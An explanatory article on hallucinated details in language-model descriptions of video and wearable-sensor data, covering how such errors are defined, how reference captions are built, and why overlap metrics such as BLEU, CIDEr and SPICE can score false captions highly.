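# Hallucinated details when language models describe video and sensor data: how they are measured and why they persist

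## What counts as a hallucinated detail in a description of video or sensor data?

Video captioning is the automatic description of video in ordinary language. Sensor captioning does the same for recordings from wearable devices such as phones and watches, whose motion sensors produce streams of numbers rather than images. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), for example, assembled paired sensor data and descriptions covering over 59.7 million hours from more than 103,000 people. In both fields, a large language model usually writes the text from the output of another component that processes the recording. The descriptions are fluent, but they often mix accurate details with hallucinations, which are details that the recording does not show.

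In a clip of about ten seconds, one person wipes a tiled wall, holding a dark patterned cloth in the left hand and a green plastic bottle in the right. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro described two people sitting on a marble floor, one with the cloth and one with the bottle, who then "squeeze and twist the fabric together". In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators corrected captions from six models, and their correction of this one changed 58 of its 77 words. The model had turned one person's two hands into two people and then described an action for the extra person.

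In *Sensor2Text*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to the motion sensors of a smartphone and a smartwatch. In one test, a person picked an item up off the floor, and the model correctly answered, "A person is picking something up." When asked about the item's shape, size and weight, the model correctly answered that it was light but invented the shape and size. In another test, someone entered a room slowly and cautiously. The model identified the entry but added that the person "seems to be in a hurry".

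### How a recording becomes a sentence

*Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) defines a VideoLLM, the usual type of model for this job, as a video encoder integrated with a large language model. Before encoding, software samples the video by keeping some still frames and discarding the rest, so the model never receives anything that happens only between the sampled frames. Khedia and colleagues let each model's provider choose how densely to sample and at what image resolution. They found a 12-fold spread in the number of input tokens (the units in which a language model handles its input and output) per second of video. Two models may therefore describe the same clip after receiving very different amounts of it. The Sensor2Text researchers gave GPT-4 just one representative frame in place of a whole video. A single frame cannot show that someone is entering a room, and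 GPT-4 described the person doing so as standing near a wall, possibly adjusting a device.

Sensor data goes through a similar step. The motion sensor in a phone or watch is an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines an accelerometer with a gyroscope, and software cuts its output into short windows. *AnyMo* (2026), a system for describing and recognizing movement from wearable sensors, represents each window as a grid of numbers with one row per moment and six columns, for acceleration along three axes and speed of rotation around three axes. Sensor2Text takes fifty readings a second and groups them in tens, so each group covers a fifth of a second.

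An encoder, which is a neural network, then turns each frame or window into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes it. A language model can't use these vectors directly, so a connecting layer converts them into the kind of vector the model uses for words. This layer can be simple. *IMU4D* (Hsu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which infers body movement and nearby objects from earbuds, watches and phones, uses a small network that converts four readings at a time. Sensor2Text uses a more elaborate layer, called a querying transformer, which reduces each segment of the recording to eight vectors. Each clip has eight segments, so the language model receives 64 vectors, which in the researchers' kitchen recordings represent sixteen seconds of someone cooking.

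The language model takes these vectors together with a written instruction and produces the description one token at a time. If x is the processed recording and the instruction, and y is the description made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The probability of a whole description is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the recording and the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the descriptions in the training set. For example, Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-TS*, train a sensor model by minimizing the sum of −log p over every token of the target text, weighting all tokens equally. The formula does not determine how much the recording affects each token's probability. In "she picks up a blue cup", the model could output the same word "blue" whether that word depended heavily on the recording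 or almost entirely on the preceding words and what the model absorbed from other texts.

A second common route bypasses the encoder. The user pastes sensor readings into the prompt as a table of numbers, which the language model processes like any other text. Two seconds of data from a six-channel sensor at fifty readings a second come to 600 numbers, and each added sensor increases the total. The AnyMo experiments compared the two routes on the simpler task of naming an activity, across 14 datasets. Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model from Google, averaged 18.5% accuracy when it received the readings as numbers and 19.7% when it received them as plotted graphs. AnyMo, which converts the signal into learned tokens for a far smaller language model, averaged 35.7%. These scores don't directly measure invented details, but they suggest that much of the signal's meaning is lost when it arrives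 as digits.

### Contradicted, unsupported and omitted

A hallucinated detail is a claim in a description that the input either contradicts or does not support. The second person in the wall-wiping clip is a contradicted claim. An unsupported claim is one that the description presents as observed but the input neither shows nor rules out. The shape of the item on the floor is probably unsupported, since a watch and a phone record how their wearer moves but very little about the shape of what the wearer is holding.

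Omission, which means leaving something important in the input out of the description, is a separate fault. It does not affect faithfulness, the degree to which the input supports the description's claims. "A person is in a room" may be completely faithful but almost useless. Liu and Wan (2023), in *Models See Hallucinations*, told their annotators to judge only whether a caption had factual errors and to ignore its completeness. Khedia and colleagues did record omissions of central events or information, but not of optional background detail.

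Researchers disagree on how broadly to define hallucination. *Distorted or Fabricated?*, a survey of the video research by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), restricts the term to output that contradicts the observable evidence. Liu and Wan also include anything that does not appear in the video. The choice matters less for video, where so much is visible that a false detail usually contradicts something on screen. The narrow definition works poorly for sensor data. Acceleration readings, for example, contain no information about colour, so a model could invent the colour of every object in the room and none of those details would count as hallucinations.

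It is also easy to confuse "unsupported" with "false". Falsity is a matter of how the world was, and support is a matter of what the input contains. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, a set of tests for language models in simulated settings, keep these apart explicitly. They specify a reference world, which holds the true state of things, and a view, which is the part that the model receives. On their definition a model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false in the reference world. A lucky guess therefore passes. Suppose a model writes "blue cup" on the basis of wrist movements and the cup really is blue. By the HalluWorld definition nothing has gone wrong, while by the standard of faithfulness the word "blue" is still a hallucinated detail, because the model had no way of finding out the colour. (HalluWorld does test for something close to this in its computer-terminal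 tasks, under the name "uncertainty overclaim": a definite answer where the context is insufficient.)

Whether to judge a detail by its truth or by its support in the video or sensor data depends on the reader's purpose. A true sentence is enough for someone who wants an accurate record of one afternoon, even if the model guessed it. But someone deciding whether to rely on the model tomorrow should care whether the data supports the sentence, because the next guess may be wrong.

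Even in video, whether a detail is contradicted or unsupported can depend on the framing of the shot. Suppose a description says "A dog is lying by the door." If the camera has the door and the floor in view throughout and there is no dog, the video contradicts the sentence. If the door is out of shot, the sentence is unsupported. Khedia and colleagues offer a test for each category. A statement is a factual error if a reviewer can "point at a frame and say 'not that'", and an unsupported inference if no viewer could verify it from the footage alone.

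The survey by Huang and colleagues divides hallucinations differently, into distortion and fabrication. Their borderline example is the output that a person is standing up. If the video shows the person sitting down and the model has reversed the movement, the error is a distortion of something visible. If the video shows no change of posture, the error is a fabrication. This division is useful for working out what went wrong inside the model, but it does not match the one between contradicted and unsupported claims, because a video of someone who stays seated contradicts "standing up" as clearly as a video of someone sitting down.

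### What the errors are about

A second way to sort hallucinated details is by subject. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) uses eight categories. Five concern things and their properties: whether an object or scene is present, what kind of object it is (a basketball described as a soccer ball), how many objects there are, what attributes they have (a blue pen described as red, a closed door as open), and where they are relative to each other. The other three concern change: what someone is doing, the order of events, and what the camera does.

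Errors about actions can be obvious. *ABMAMBA* (2026), which presents a video captioning model, reports the output "A person is running." for a video of someone standing still and gesturing. Errors of order are harder to spot because every event described did happen, just in a different sequence.

When a camera moves, everything in the picture shifts, and a model can mistake that shift for movement in the scene. In one clip that Khedia and colleagues analyzed, small dark balls roll about on a white surface while the camera moves forward. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the camera as standing still and then turning to the right. With a still camera, the balls' drift towards the edges of the picture could only mean that they were rolling towards the viewer, which is how the model described them. The annotator corrected the direction to towards the background and marked the caption for both the camera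 error and the error it had caused about the balls. Such overlaps are common enough that counts by category should not be added together as if each error had a single type.

The eight categories do not cover causes and inner states. Khedia and colleagues include these under "unsupported inference", which covers statements about intent, emotion, identity, cause and relationship that the video does not support. "In a hurry" belongs under this heading, and it shows how the two ways of sorting combine. It describes a state of mind, which goes beyond what motion sensors record, but it also implies speed, which the sensor data could well have contradicted because the person was moving slowly.

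### Why the tone matters

Models usually state their guesses as plain facts, which makes hallucinated details hard to spot. In one kitchen recording, a person was peeling a potato, but the head camera was badly angled. Sensor2Text, which used data from body-worn sensors, produced "A person is peeling a potato." VideoLLaMA, a video model, produced "The person is cutting a cake with a knife." Both sentences sound equally certain, so a reader with only the text can't tell which one to believe. A single sentence can also combine an observed action with a guessed object. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* therefore proposes marking the exact words that are wrong instead of judging the sentence as a whole.

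In the published Sensor2Text conversations, hedging words are a poor guide to whether a detail is hallucinated. "Seems to be in a hurry" is hedged but wrong, while GPT-4's description of the item on the floor as "likely flat" is also hedged, and the researchers marked it correct. The reasons a model gives are unreliable too, and an invented reason makes an invented detail look better supported. Rastogi and colleagues point out that explanations of sensor data may describe patterns over time that are absent from the signal.

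Hallucinated details have wider consequences when software, rather than a person, uses the caption. Search tools for video libraries often search the caption text, so if a clip of one person wiping a wall is captioned as two people washing a cloth, a search for two people washing a cloth would return that clip.

### The blue cup

The sentence "She picks up a blue cup" contains at least four claims: the person is a woman, she picks something up, it is a cup, and it is blue. A checker can compare each claim with the relevant moment in the video. If the cup is red, the video contradicts the claim about colour, and anyone with the same footage can confirm this. Checking may not be possible if the room is dark or a hand hides the cup.

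Suppose the only input is an accelerometer on her wrist. It records three numbers at each instant, which reflect the wrist's motion and the pull of gravity. This signal has a fair chance of supporting "picks up", and could contradict it if the wrist lay still throughout. Some doubt remains because, as *AnyMo* notes, different activities can produce similar inertial patterns.

The sensor data give much weaker support for a detail like "a cup". Hsu and colleagues treat objects as their model's most ambiguous outputs. The model infers them from learned associations between movements and the objects people usually handle while making them. On one dataset, with five sensors on the body, only about 27% of the objects it named were right. They also write that reconstructing the full scene from a few motion sensors "would require substantial hallucination".

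Nothing in the recording supports the word "blue". If she repeated exactly the same movement with a red cup of the same shape and weight, the recording x would be identical, so p(y | x) would be identical too, and the model would give "blue" the same probability both times. If it wrote "blue" both times, it would be right once, and no one could tell from the recordings which time that was. A larger language model would have the same problem, because its two inputs would also be identical.

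Whether a detail is supported depends on which sensor recorded the event. Chen and colleagues argue that armbands measuring muscle activity make it possible to tell cutting a potato from cutting a cucumber, which body tracking may fail to do. The same sentence can therefore be faithful to one recording of an event and unfaithful to another. To check the colour of the cup, a checker needs evidence from outside the accelerometer recording, such as camera footage of the same moment. If the footage showed that the cup was blue, the description would be true, but the model would still have guessed the colour.

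## What are generated descriptions compared with?

Checking every claim in a description against the recording is slow, so researchers often score the description against a reference caption, a second description of the same recording that they treat as correct. Any mistake or gap in the reference caption therefore distorts the score. Researchers get these captions in four ways: people write them from scratch, people correct a model's draft, a language model writes them from activity labels and signal features, or a program generates them from the signal by fixed rules.

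### Captions that people write from scratch

MSR-VTT (2016), one of the earliest large video datasets, pairs 10,000 clips with one-sentence captions of about ten words, written by paid online workers. ActivityNet Captions (2017) has about 50 words per video and ties each sentence to a start and end time. For *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators rated samples from these two datasets and six newer ones, some of which contain captions written by models.

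Seven of the eight datasets had no detailed policy on what a caption should describe, so the researchers spent a year writing one with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other professionals. Their specification divides a description into five aspects: the subject, the scene, motion, spatial layout and the camera. It defines more than 200 terms under these aspects, with rules for borderline cases. For instance, "bird's-eye view" means that the camera looks straight down, not just that it is high up. The specification covers only what a viewer can observe, and excludes words like "inspiring" because another viewer may not agree.

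The annotators rated each aspect from 1 to 5. A 5 means nothing needs changing, a 4 means roughly one sentence needs work, and a 3 means more than two do. A 2 means more than half of the caption is wrong, and a 1 means the caption needs a complete rewrite or doesn't mention the aspect at all. The table gives some of the results.

| Captions | Average words | Subject | Scene | Motion | Spatial | Camera |
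|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT (people) | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ActivityNet Captions (people) | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| UltraVideo (model) | 824 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| TUNA-Bench (trained experts) | 200 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Crowdworkers, on the researchers' own clips | 110 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Model drafts, on the researchers' own clips | 395 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

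A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that a caption is false. MSR-VTT gets 1.0 for the camera because its captions never mention the camera, but the raters found no major problem with hallucinated content, since ten-word captions leave little room for it. Cen and colleagues warn against comparing one dataset with another, because the videos and the level of detail differ so much.

The last two rows are easier to compare because both concern the researchers' own clips of about six seconds. The crowdworkers had no training, and their only instruction was to describe the subject, background, motion and camera in detail. Their captions rated worse than a model's unedited drafts in every aspect. The drafts had an advantage because the model wrote them from experts' labels of features such as camera movement. Many of the crowdworkers' errors came from a lack of vocabulary. One described an ordinary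 building as a "circular tower" because a fisheye lens had bent its straight lines. If that caption served as the reference, a model that described the building correctly would lose points.

All the raters had been trained on the new specification, which gives an advantage to captions that follow it. The researchers' own final captions scored a perfect 5.0 in every aspect, but annotators had already revised them until they found nothing left to change. The score therefore reflects that procedure more than how an outsider would judge the captions.

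### True details that the reference leaves out

Even an accurate caption leaves out most of a video. Suppose a model describes a kitchen scene in 20 claims, 18 true and two false. The reference caption contains 12 of the true claims but omits the other six, such as that the window is open and the kettle is steel, because its author had no reason to include them. A scorer that counts every claim absent from the reference as a hallucination would report eight hallucinations (20 − 12) instead of two.

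*video-SALMONN 2* (2025), which presents a model for video with sound, uses this strict rule in its evaluation. GPT-3.5 receives the model's caption and a list of the events in the video, but not the video itself. Any event in the caption that is absent from the list counts as a hallucination, and so does any listed event that the caption gets wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of events on the list. If the kitchen list had 15 entries, the rate would be 8/15, or 53%, although only 10% of the model's claims were false. A model that stated only the 12 matching facts would score 0%. The distortion depends on how complete the list is, and it is greatest for models that describe more than the list's author did.

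A more lenient scorer could count only claims that conflict with the reference, but it would then miss any false detail about something the reference doesn't cover. If both false claims in the kitchen description were of this sort, the scorer would count no errors.

*Omni-Captioner* (2025), which covers detailed descriptions of video and audio, has this problem. Its fill-in-the-blank test catches cases where a model describes a real detail wrongly. The researchers say they can't reliably measure content unrelated to the recording, because a detail missing from the reference may still be present in the recording. Neither the strict nor the lenient rule can solve this, because the reference doesn't contain the information needed to tell a true extra detail from an invented one.

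### Drafts that people correct

A longer reference would reduce the problem, but long captions are hard to write. Cen and colleagues aimed for 200 to 400 words per clip and found this demanding even for trained experts, so they had a model write the captions and people check them. Annotators first label features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake. A model then drafts a caption from these labels, an annotator lists what is wrong or missing, and the model revises the draft. The annotator and model repeat the last two steps until the caption seems accurate, and a reviewer checks the result.

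This took about 15 minutes per video, the same time the crowdworkers needed to write from scratch, but it produced captions 3.7 times as long. One round of critique and revision was enough in 95% of cases. Drafts were weakest on spatial layout, where "left" can mean the left of the picture or a person's own left.

A reference made by correcting a model's draft may also contain false details that the annotator missed. An annotator reading a fluent draft looks for things to fix and leaves in whatever doesn't stand out. In one published example, a draft description of a diver ended by saying that the focus was on "his athletic form and the precision of his dive". The annotator corrected the position of his legs and the direction he faced but left this remark almost unchanged in the final caption, even though the specification forbids subjective comments of this kind.

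In another example, four men are playing with water balloons. The draft placed a man with curly hair "on the far left" and a man with glasses to his right. The annotator wrote that the man with glasses was on the left of the curly-haired man. The final caption kept the curly-haired man "on the far left" and put the man with glasses "to his left". Both can be true only if "left" refers to the picture in one phrase and to the man's own body in the other, which is the confusion the researchers had trained their annotators to avoid.

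The revising model can also change details it wasn't asked to change. In the draft caption for a clip of skaters, the first skater's leggings have two white stripes on each side. In the final caption they have three, although the critique didn't mention the stripes. A reader with only the text can't tell which number is right.

These few cases come from a small set of published examples, so they don't show how often such errors go uncorrected. But if a draft's mistake stays in the reference, a model that makes the same mistake gets credit, and a model that describes the clip correctly loses points. The model that wrote the draft and closely related models are the most likely to make that mistake. Even where the draft was right, its wording and choice of details give those models an advantage.

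### Captions that a language model writes

Annotators can describe a video by watching it, but few people can tell what happened from columns of acceleration readings. Sensor researchers have therefore often had a language model write the captions, usually after telling it what the person being recorded was doing.

In *LLaSA*, Imran, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a model that answers questions about motion-sensor data. To create training material, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, write 35,960 narrations, which they called SensorCaps. For each recording, they gave GPT-4o-mini the name of the activity, the accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and some computed features. These included moving averages, a frequency analysis (which helps reveal repetitive movements such as steps) and the minimum, maximum, median and variance on each axis. They told it to describe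 the signal's main characteristics in 20 to 25 words, then write a step-by-step narration of up to 500 words, and to use descriptive terms "that aren't vague". Writing a long, specific text about a short stretch of movement leaves a lot of room for details that the sensor didn't record.

GPT-4o-mini also seems to have been poor at interpreting the raw readings. Imran and colleagues gave it sensor data without the name of the activity and asked it to choose from a list. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of each activity's cases that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.10 and 0.25 across five datasets. LLaSA scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so the signal did contain the information needed. GPT-4o-mini was therefore probably working backwards from the label when it wrote SensorCaps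 narrations about how the readings reveal, for example, that someone is climbing stairs. Its statements about averages and peaks may still be accurate, because those figures were in the prompt.

Imran and colleagues had three other language models rate the question-and-answer pairs they built from the narrations. Each model rated at least 93% of the pairs above 4 out of 5. This agreement is weak evidence that the text is true to the sensor data, though the researchers take it as proof of quality. The judges were also general-purpose language models, and they were given the label and the narration. An answer that fit the label and sounded plausible could score highly whatever the sensor readings were.

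In an example from the first version of the work, for which GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the narrations, LLaSA was asked what the data revealed about the ground under a runner. It answered that the person was probably "running on uneven terrain with obstacles or inclines". Rapid changes in orientation and high acceleration are normal in running, so they are poor evidence of obstacles. Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o judge such answers against the activity label, the sensor's position and a standard answer that GPT-4o had also written. If the standard answer also mentioned rough ground, the invented terrain would have counted in LLaSA's favour.

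Model-written captions can be accurate when they describe only the data. For *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for describing time series, researchers checked about 2,900 such captions by hand against the underlying numbers and found more than 98.6% factually correct. The claims they checked were about statistics and trends, which anyone with the numbers can verify, so this result doesn't carry over to narration about terrain or intentions.

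Some references deliberately include information that the sensors did not record. *LENS* (2025) trains a model to describe people's mental health from sensor data. Its reference narratives are based on short self-report questionnaires. A language model polishes the wording, and several others check that the narratives still match the questionnaire answers. Even if the narratives match what people reported, the sensor data may not support them. If someone reported feeling hopeless on a day when their movements were ordinary, the reference would still mention hopelessness, and a model that guessed it would score well.

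Researchers also use purely model-written references for video. *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (2025) replaces ActivityNet's sparse captions with detailed ones. Several models draft a description of each segment, and a stronger model merges the drafts into a "ground-truth" caption. Merging can fill gaps and remove a mistake that only one model makes. It is less likely to remove mistakes the models share, because several drafts with the same error look like confirmation. The researchers then insert errors into these captions to produce false versions for training, so the model also learns to prefer any mistakes already in the "ground-truth" captions.

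### Captions from fixed rules

A program can also write captions without a language model. *TIMECAP* (Rosenblattl, Gurbanova and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does this for iPhone and Apple Watch data. The program, TimeCap, produced MHCap, a collection of 7,005,763 captions covering 908,944 person-days from 2,081 people. Seven of the data's 19 channels hold continuous measurements such as steps, heart rate and energy use. The other twelve mark when the person was asleep, in bed, or doing an activity such as walking or yoga.

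TimeCap has four components, which the researchers call extractors. The first three follow the types of caption that Zhang and colleagues developed.

- The statistical extractor calculates the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation of each continuous channel and puts them into a sentence. For heart rate it ignores zeros, which would drag the average down. It produced 14.3% of the captions.
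- The structural extractor looks for spikes and trends and produced 45.6%. A heart-rate spike has to reach 100 beats per minute and stand out from its surroundings by at least five. To find a trend, the program fits a straight line to stretches of different lengths and keeps those where the line fits well enough and the change is large enough.
- The semantic extractor reads the channels that mark sleep and activities. It finds each unbroken interval, discards the very short ones and states the activity with its start and end times. These captions make up 12.4%.
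- The cross-channel extractor adds measurements to those intervals and produced the remaining 27.7%. A walk, for example, gets its step count, distance, heart rate and energy use. By combining the two sleep channels, the extractor can also find times when someone was in bed but awake.

The researchers fixed every threshold in advance, so the same data always gives the same captions. If a caption about a heart-rate spike looks wrong, a checker can find the rule behind it and see whether the readings met the threshold. If the threshold is badly chosen, the researchers can change it and regenerate all seven million captions. Nobody can trace or correct a GPT-4o-mini narration this way, and a second run may produce a different one. Rosenblattl and colleagues also point out that when a language model writes the references, a test partly measures how well other models imitate that model.

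A traceable caption can still be wrong about the world. If missing data appears in the record as zeros, TimeCap may describe it as an event, which the researchers list as a problem to fix. The semantic captions also depend on correct markers. The team applied TimeCap to a laboratory study of stress, where it produced captions such as "The user was in a stress phase between second 1904 and 2578". The word "stress" comes from a channel that marks the phases of the experiment, so someone who stayed calm through that phase would get the same word.

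The captions also contain only details that someone wrote a rule for, and no rule could produce "she entered the room cautiously" or "he was looking for his keys". Each type of caption has 20 sentence templates, so the wording is repetitive. The settings also limit the captions to four spikes per channel. If a model correctly described a fifth, a strict scorer would count it as a hallucination, as with the open window in the kitchen.

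Rosenblattl and colleagues tested the captions by training a model on them. The model predicted health outcomes better than one trained without them in 29 of 32 comparisons. This is good evidence that the captions are useful for training, but the test doesn't measure how many of them are true. The researchers also didn't compare the captions with ones that a language model had written for the same data.

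### What a good reference needs

A good reference caption starts with a written specification of what annotators must describe. Without one, a detail may be missing from the caption because it wasn't in the video, because the annotator overlooked it or because the annotator thought it unimportant. If the specification requires annotators to count the people in every clip, a scorer can treat an extra person in the generated description as an error with some confidence, although the annotator may still have missed someone. If it doesn't require them to describe a kettle in the scene, the scorer should check the video before marking "steel kettle" as false.

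At least two people should then annotate each recording independently. If both write that the cup is blue, a slip is unlikely, and if they disagree, a third person can look again. The rate of disagreement also helps readers judge whether small differences between models' scores are meaningful. MSR-VTT had several independent captions per clip but no published specification. Cen and colleagues had a detailed specification, but their reviewers saw the first annotator's work before judging it, so they could have adopted its wording and missed the same errors. The review still seems to have helped. A model trained on reviewed critiques picked the corrected caption over the draft 89.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% for one trained on unreviewed critiques. But the correct answers in this test came from the same review process, which may have favoured the first model.

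The reference should also come from the same input the model receives. GPT-4V wrote the captions in ShareGPT4Video, one of the datasets Cen and colleagues rated, from still frames taken every two seconds. The captions often get camera movement wrong, for example by describing a moving shot as static. A model that received the full video and described the movement correctly would lose points for contradicting these captions. References based on more information than the model receives also distort scores. If someone watches the footage and writes "she picks up a blue cup", a model that has only the wrist sensor data will get credit for guessing "blue". To prevent this, annotators who work from footage need to record which details someone could establish from the sensor data alone.

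Annotating videos by hand is expensive. At 15 minutes per video, the roughly 4,000 videos in the collection by Cen and colleagues amount to about 1,000 hours of work, and a second independent annotation would double that. New annotators also needed six weeks to three months of paid training before they were accurate enough to start. The researchers say this training is the main reason they stopped at 4,000 videos.

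## Why can a caption-overlap score be high when the caption is false?

A caption-overlap score measures how much wording a model's caption shares with a reference caption. A program can compute it in almost no time, without a human judge. A false detail often takes up only one word, so a caption containing it can still match most of the reference and score much higher than a true caption that describes the same event in different words.

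### Counting shared words

IBM researchers published BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, the program calculates the precision pₙ, the share of the caption's n-grams that also appear in a reference. Repeating a word earns no extra credit, so "the the the" counts as one match if the reference contains "the" once. The usual version, BLEU-4, combines the four precisions:

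BLEU-4 = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short captions. It equals 1 if the caption is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the caption.

Suppose the reference is "a man pours water from a blue bottle into a glass on the table", and a model writes the same sentence but replaces "blue" with "red". Thirteen of its 14 words match. Longer sequences match unless they contain "red", so 11 of 13 two-word sequences, 9 of 12 three-word sequences and 7 of 11 four-word sequences match. The product of these four fractions is 3/8, and its fourth root is about 0.78.

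Now suppose another model writes the true caption "someone fills a cup from a bottle". It shares four of its seven words with the reference and one two-word sequence, "from a", but no three-word sequence. That makes p₃ zero, so the whole score is zero. Some versions of BLEU use smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive numbers, but the score remains very low.

BLEU penalizes unmatched words without regard to their meaning. If the model had written "azure" instead of "red", the caption would have been true but still scored 0.78. The penalty depends partly on the word's position, because a word near the start or end of a sentence belongs to fewer n-grams. "A dog pours water from a blue bottle into a glass on the table" therefore scores 0.86, higher than the caption with the wrong colour.

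Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, tried to fix several of BLEU's faults, also for machine translation. METEOR pairs up individual words and accepts matches between different forms of a word or between synonyms, so "azure" could match "blue". It also uses recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the caption, and gives recall (R) nine times the weight of precision (P):

F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

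The program then reduces F by up to half if the matching words are scattered rather than in unbroken runs.

ROUGE is a family of scores for text summaries, where the main concern is whether the summary covers the important content. Captioning researchers mostly use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. The table shows the scores for the two bottle captions, with ROUGE-L weighting precision and recall equally.

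| Caption | True? | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a man pours water from a red bottle into a glass on the table | No | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| someone fills a cup from a bottle | Yes | 0 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

### Counting what matters more

Later scores try to give more credit for the words that carry the meaning. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed theirs for image captions. It measures how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe the picture. The program turns each sentence into a list of weights, one for each n-gram. An n-gram's weight is its share of the sentence's n-grams multiplied by log(N/d), where N is the number of images in the dataset and d is the number whose references contain that n-gram. For n-grams of each length, the score is the average cosine similarity between the caption's weights g(c) and those of its m references:

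CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σⱼ cos(g(c), g(sⱼ))

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The final score averages the results for n from one to four.

The weighting stops common phrases from adding much to the score, but it also reduces the penalty for some errors. If "blue" appears in the references for one image in ten, the logarithmic factor in its weight is 2.3. For a word that appears for one image in a thousand, it is 6.9. A wrong colour therefore usually lowers the score less than a wrong rare object, even when the colour is what the reader needs to know. Vedantam and colleagues chose to measure how human-like a caption is, noting that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like".

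Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) pointed out that metrics that compare word sequences give "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" a high similarity score because both contain the phrase "standing on top of a". Their metric, *SPICE*, instead uses a parser to break captions into objects, attributes and relations, such as "girl", "girl is young" and "girl on top of court". It then combines precision and recall over these statements, counting synonyms as matches.

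This is much closer to checking claims, but the program still compares the caption with references and never uses the image. Suppose the parser finds five objects, one attribute and four relations in each of the long bottle sentences. Only the attribute differs, so nine of the ten statements match and the false caption scores 0.9.

*BERTScore* (2019) presents a general score for comparing generated text with a reference. A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. Precision is the average similarity between each word in the caption and the most similar word in the reference. Recall starts from the reference's words instead. A caption that says "cup" can therefore get credit when the reference says "glass". But "red" and "blue" occur in similar sentences, so their vectors tend to be similar too. If their similarity were 0.9 and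 every other word matched perfectly, the false bottle caption would have a precision of 13.9/14, or 0.99.

### Captions that named absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tested whether captions with good overlap scores also named the right objects. The models they studied described photographs in sentences of about nine words. To count the errors, the researchers created a measure called CHAIR, which has two versions:

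CHAIRᵢ = (named objects that are not in the image) / (all named objects)

CHAIRₛ = (captions that name an absent object) / (all captions)

CHAIR searches a caption for 80 types of object that annotators had labelled in the MSCOCO photo collection. It makes plural words singular and uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as "person", and it has rules for compounds, so "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. An object counts as present if the photo's labels include it or a human-written reference caption mentions it. Using either source alone would make CHAIR count some real objects as hallucinations, because the labels cover dining tables but people also write "table" for a coffee table, and human-written captions leave out many labelled objects.

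For a photo of a woman talking on a phone, a model called NBT generated the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." There was no bench, so one of the three objects in the caption was absent and CHAIRᵢ was 0.33. A model called TopDown generated only "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The caption with the invented bench still scored higher on CIDEr (0.87 against 0.54) and SPICE (0.22 against 0.13). The correct caption scored slightly higher on METEOR (0.26 against 0.23).

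In the main test, each model named at least one absent object in between 7.4% and 17.7% of its captions. Training a model to raise its CIDEr score sometimes increased that share. TopDown's CIDEr rose from 1.08 to 1.17 after this training (scores can exceed 1 because the usual version of CIDEr multiplies them by ten). Its METEOR and SPICE scores also rose slightly, but the share of its captions with an absent object went from 8.4% to 13.6%. Of the five models tested with and without this training, that share rose in three, stayed the same in one and fell in one. A rising CIDEr score therefore doesn't show whether a model invents fewer objects or more.

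The researchers also measured how each caption's score correlated with the absence of invented objects. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.32 across three models and three scoring methods, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. SPICE had the highest correlation for each model, but even its scores only weakly indicated whether a particular caption contained an invented object.

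BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr penalize an invented object because the word for it fails to match the references. But the penalty is often small, enough correct words can outweigh it, and a true object that the references omit gets the same penalty. Researchers sometimes overstate the problem, as when *ProCap* (Das Adhikary, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2026) states that these metrics do not penalize invented objects.

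CHAIR avoids that confusion only for the objects on its list. An invented violin would not count, because MSCOCO has no label for violins. CHAIR also doesn't check colours, actions, numbers, positions or the order of events, so the caption with the red bottle would get a perfect score of 0. And it measures only part of what people value in a caption. When Rohrbach and colleagues added CHAIR to CIDEr, the correlation with people's ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.32.

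### Checking the scores against human judgments of video

Liu and Wan ran a broader test in 2023, covering video and every kind of factual error. They used 200 videos from ActivityNet Captions and 100 from YouCook2, which contains cooking videos, and obtained captions from five models for each set. Three graduate students rated the factual accuracy of each caption paragraph from 1 to 5, labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect, and marked the wrong words. Liu and Wan used the majority verdict, or the middle rating if all three students rated a paragraph differently. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.56 for individual words in the ActivityNet captions to 0.78 for paragraphs in the cooking captions.

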